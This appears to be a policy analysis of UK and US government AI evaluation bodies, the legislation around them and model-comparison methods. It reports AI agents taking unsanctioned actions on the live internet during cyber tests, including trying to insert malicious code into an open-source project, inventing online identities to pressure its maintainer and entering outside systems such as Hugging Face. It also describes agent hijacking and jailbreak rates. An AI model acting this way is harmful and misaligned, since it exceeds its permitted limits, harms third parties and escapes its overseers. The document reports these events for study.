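The April evaluation measured what a model could do when testers told it to attack. On 28 July the institute found that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations without being told to, during a routine test in which they had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the test was run 122 times across several models. In ten of those runs, according to the institute, an agent "took autonomous, unsanctioned action on the live internet". Agents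 tried to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. Most of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the rest involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol.

The institute disclosed the incident on 4 August and admitted that its own choices had contributed. It had made the tasks very hard, and mistakes in the set-up sometimes made it appear that no legitimate solution existed. It had also left internet access on and used versions of the models that are not on sale. These conditions don't fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs an agent acted this way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

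Narayan (2026) offered another partial excuse in *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement of 7 September on this incident and others at OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan wrote that in some of the cases the models had been told they were in a simulation and continued to treat their environment as simulated after they reached the real internet. On 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra, which was not in the July test, carried out unsanctioned attacks of the same general kind in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. On 23 October the institute published a follow-up study of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

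The institute stopped all the relevant testing, investigated itself and published what it found. It then began to tighten its limits on internet access, strengthen the isolation of its test environments and monitor evaluations as they run. It acknowledged that live monitoring would have revealed the July behaviour sooner. Narayan was blunter about the summer's incidents as a whole, saying that comprehensive monitoring and the existing good practice advised by the NCSC "would have almost certainly prevented" them. This is awkward for the institute because its job includes advising companies on how to control their models.

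The government responded more specifically to these incidents than to the April scores. It had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on biosecurity and one to build the capability to respond to incidents caused by AI agents. In August the NCSC published advice on using agents securely. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers said in October that they would look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, and would consider adding protection against loss of control to a bill already before Parliament. The institute's incident was one of several that summer, so it can't fully explain the government's response.

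### What became of the frontier AI bill

Britain has no frontier AI law as of December 2026. In 2024 Peter Kyle promised a bill that would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, independent of its department, and he expected to introduce it in that parliamentary session, Tech Monitor reported. The government's next programme, which the King announced on 13 May 2026, a month after the Mythos evaluation, contained 37 bills but no plans for further regulation of AI, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI but is 'exploring' targeted action* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that in September ministers declined to support a backbencher's bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, though they were "exploring" narrower measures.

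The closest thing to a substitute is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly covers essential services such as energy and health. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government tabled it on 19 October to help find out how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026) reads the clause much more broadly in a hostile commentary, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. On this reading, if an energy company used a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier wherever in the world it was. Ministers could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and impose sanctions if it refused. Even on that reading, the powers would depend on who uses a model and would not give the institute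 a general right to see models before release.

The lack of such a right was one of ten gaps that MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified in November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Others included the absence of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to halt a model's deployment. The committee praised the institute's work but pointed out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access nor any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. Because cooperation was voluntary, Narayan could only appeal to developers the month before: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system".

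The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent testing in a BBC interview on 6 December. He argued that the United States and China dominate frontier development, and that Britain could lose access to their technology if it legislated alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He said a UK AI law was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026).

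There is some evidence for this worry. Anthropic apparently kept Mythos Preview from the EU, which has an AI law, while the British institute was able to test it. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. But the gap is only four percentage points, and the EU's AI law may not explain all of it. If these figures are a fair guide, a British testing law would delay only a few models. The greater danger is that those few would include the most capable ones, as apparently happened with Mythos Preview in the EU.

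Under the voluntary system, the government has had to negotiate for access that Kyle's bill was supposed to secure by law. Narayan told Parliament in October that ministers had spent several weeks working with the developers and the US government to "retain" the institute's access to the most powerful models before release. They succeeded, and by then the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

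## The US centre's reports on Chinese models and the 2026 order to stop publishing

The American centre reported only on Chinese models, while the British institute was publishing results on American ones such as Claude Mythos. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, the centre was to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results, and it released six such reports between September 2025 and September 2026. In the middle of that period, White House officials reportedly ordered it to stop publishing.

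### The first two reports

The first report compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

The gap was wider on security. In an agent hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as an email, to divert it from its user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on American frontier models. When testers used a common jailbreak, that model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as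 many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

The second report, in December 2025, covered Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American models. The gap varied by subject. Kimi scored 93% on one mathematics benchmark, slightly above GPT-5, but solved only 40% of a set of hacking challenges, compared with 74% for GPT-5. Its answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

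### How the centre counts months

In May 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro "about 8 months" behind the frontier. A minister can easily remember a lag in months, but calculating it from test scores takes several steps.

The centre borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory, which treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

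p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The centre then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, in this case from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. It gives equal weight to five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On the final scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten.

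DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving a task, the formula gives GPT-5.5 about a 93% chance. The centre measures the lag in months by finding an American model with a similar score to DeepSeek V4 and counting back to its release. The match was GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

The best American score rose by roughly 460 points in those eight months, or nearly 60 points a month. DeepSeek V4's margin of error was 28 points, equal to only about half a month of progress at that rate. The choice of benchmarks matters far more. On those DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model looked about as good as American models released two months earlier.

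The difference comes from DeepSeek V4's uneven results across benchmarks. In the centre's tests, it beat Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and came within a point of it on graduate-level science questions, but trailed by 14 to 17 points on abstract reasoning, hacking and a software test the centre had built. The reasoning and software tasks were not public, so DeepSeek V4 is unlikely to have seen them in training, and the centre had committed to its benchmarks before it knew the results. Those are good reasons to prefer the eight-month figure to the two-month one. The evidence is weakest on hacking, where DeepSeek V4 had only one benchmark score, which the centre had estimated from a subset of the tasks.

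### Is the gap closing?

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, estimated that, for hacking alone, the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The British and American bodies mostly agree where they measured the same thing, although the American figure of eight months seems to conflict with this estimate. The table includes results from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June.

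| Chinese model | Who tested it, and on what | Closest American model | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, all five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, "The Last Ones" | Below Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all domains | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
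| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, "The Last Ones" | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The two bodies used different hacking tasks and both matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6, which makes the four-month figure for short tasks fairly solid. The lag is longer on The Last Ones, the simulated company network, where a model has to keep a plan going over many steps. The British institute treats that result as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks, and because a model may stall there through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

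The centre estimated an overall lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 and about six for GLM-5.2, so the lag did not widen between the two reports. But the gap in ability can grow even as the lag shrinks, because the lag is the time since a matching model came out and leaves out any progress made after that. GLM-5.2 matched a model from February, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out in April. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Mythos Preview scored 57%. The British institute warned that its estimate was not a prediction of whether open-weight models would repeat the April jump in ability.

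In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry of the research group Epoch AI later estimated that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. This does not suggest that Chinese models caught up quickly. However, Epoch used its own index, so the higher figure does not show that the gap had widened again.

For a government, the lag mainly measures how long defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a model with a given hacking ability and run it without the developer's safeguards. The lag doesn't account for cost. The British institute estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the weaker model for the price of one with the stronger.

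### The joint test of Kimi K3

The two institutes tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, together and published the results on 23 July 2026, a week after its release and four days before Moonshot was due to make the weights public. The timing mattered because nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps in the British tests that spring, so if the conditions were comparable, Kimi K3 was about five months behind on this task. On ExploitBench, it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, which is the most serious result. The strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

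Kimi K3 also completed the whole range once in ten attempts. The 95% interval for its true success rate runs from under 1% to about 45%. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. As with Mythos Preview in April, the conclusion was that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access. By July, four publicly released closed models had also completed the range.

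The institutes called the assessment preliminary because the way Kimi K3 was hosted limited them to a few tests. Its overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on that benchmark in the joint test and 21% in the centre's own report, so a difference of a few points between models is weak evidence that one is better at hacking.

### Measurement and trade rivalry

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the first DeepSeek report to announce that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The centre belongs to his department, which also promotes American exports. His remarks fit Carvao's criticism that the renamed centre put competitiveness above all. American companies also have a use for the findings. In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which sells a competing product, cited the centre's assessment of GLM-5.3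 in a warning about that model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

The centre publishes its methods in some detail, including the formula, the token budgets and the software around the models. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers and reproduced some of the developers' own scores to check that it had set them up properly. For GLM-5.2, it also used a prompt from Z.ai that raised the model's mathematics scores by 5 to 10%.

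The results do not always favour the United States either. In 2025, the centre found DeepSeek's best model more expensive to use than a comparable American one, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks it tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded. An office producing propaganda would probably not have published these findings.

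But publishing its methods can't resolve a complaint about which models the centre chooses to report on. Its six reports contain a good deal about the weaknesses of Chinese models and include American models only as a standard of comparison.

### The order of 2 June 2026

The centre had had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Four weeks later, the president gave other agencies the lead role in testing models for hacking ability.

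That order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to such models for up to 30 days.

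Those 30 days come before a developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public gets it. The government can also help to choose the partners. Anthropic had similarly limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations. The order rules out any mandatory licensing or approval of new models, so a company can still release a model that the NSA considers dangerous.

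Industry's objections seem to have shaped the order more than any test result did. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump called off a signing planned for 21 May because he disliked the text and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. An earlier draft had reportedly allowed 90 days for review. The final order cites the "new national security considerations" that come with advanced AI, but names no model, incident or evaluation. Its emphasis on finding and patching software flaws suggests, but does not establish, that the drafters had Mythos Preview in mind. The order's link to the centre's own evidence is even weaker, since the centre's latest public report had described a Chinese model as eight months behind.

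The order does not name the centre. It gives the director of NIST, the centre's parent agency, a consulting role through the commerce secretary. According to Gizmodo's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

### The halt to publication

A week after the order, the Journal reported that the White House had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who gave the instruction. In its headline, the Journal attributed the move to growing "National-Security Concerns". There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a detailed account of which attacks a model can carry out would help attackers choose their tools. That case is much weaker for summary scores like those the centre had been publishing.

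Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help outside researchers and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek help American businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms".

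Reports on Chinese models soon resumed. The centre's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, but it gives Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so the full version came out at least nine days after its date. The Kimi K3 test followed on 23 July and the GLM-5.3 assessment on 17 September. Budd's letter may have helped, but the Action Plan's instruction to publish evaluations of Chinese models could explain on its own why the reports resumed.

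The centre has not published an assessment of an American model since the halt, and the gap began before the June instruction. Its news list on the NIST website shows the three reports on Chinese models and some general guidance, but no assessment of an American model since the joint test of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024.

Some results for American models still come out indirectly. The GLM-5.2 report included scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for comparison, and the centre had tested versions of these models with some safeguards switched off. So it still had special access to American models and was allowed to publish at least a few numbers. The centre has completed more than 40 evaluations but has published only about eight assessments of named models, including the two joint reports of 2024. The two totals may not be counted the same way, since the first DeepSeek report alone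 covered three models, but most of the work is clearly unpublished.

Members of Congress from both parties asked for more information that August. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, criticised the centre for lacking a permanent director and for no longer publishing on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. The June instruction can't fully explain that omission, because the DeepSeek V4 report of 1 May had already left the subject out. In *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026), five Democratic senators objected to the administration's "opaque standards" for judging the risk from a model. Semafor reported that the administration had finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but would not say whether it would publish it.

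Jim Banks, a Republican, was more worried about models that companies had not released. An OpenAI model had got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without any human telling it to, and it took several days for anyone to identify it as responsible. Anthropic had disclosed that its models had also entered outside systems. A test shortly before release would come too late to prevent an incident during development. *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes his questions to the Treasury secretary about federal oversight of unreleased models.

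### The White House accord

Press accounts give these incidents as the background to the next federal step. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as Washington's response to "the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet". *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, linked the pressure on the administration to the hacking by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Neither account mentions an evaluation by the centre.

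The companies agreed to work to keep their systems from hacking "in unintended ways", and to let independent auditors assess whether the systems work as intended. Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning the companies face no legal penalty for breaking it, though it refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

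The centre has no evident role in the accord. A new Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, is responsible for putting it into practice. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the companies set up their own body for safety and security standards. Writing voluntary standards with industry is one of the centre's six official functions, so such a body could take over part of its work. The centre has meanwhile issued guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation, similar to what went wrong in July.
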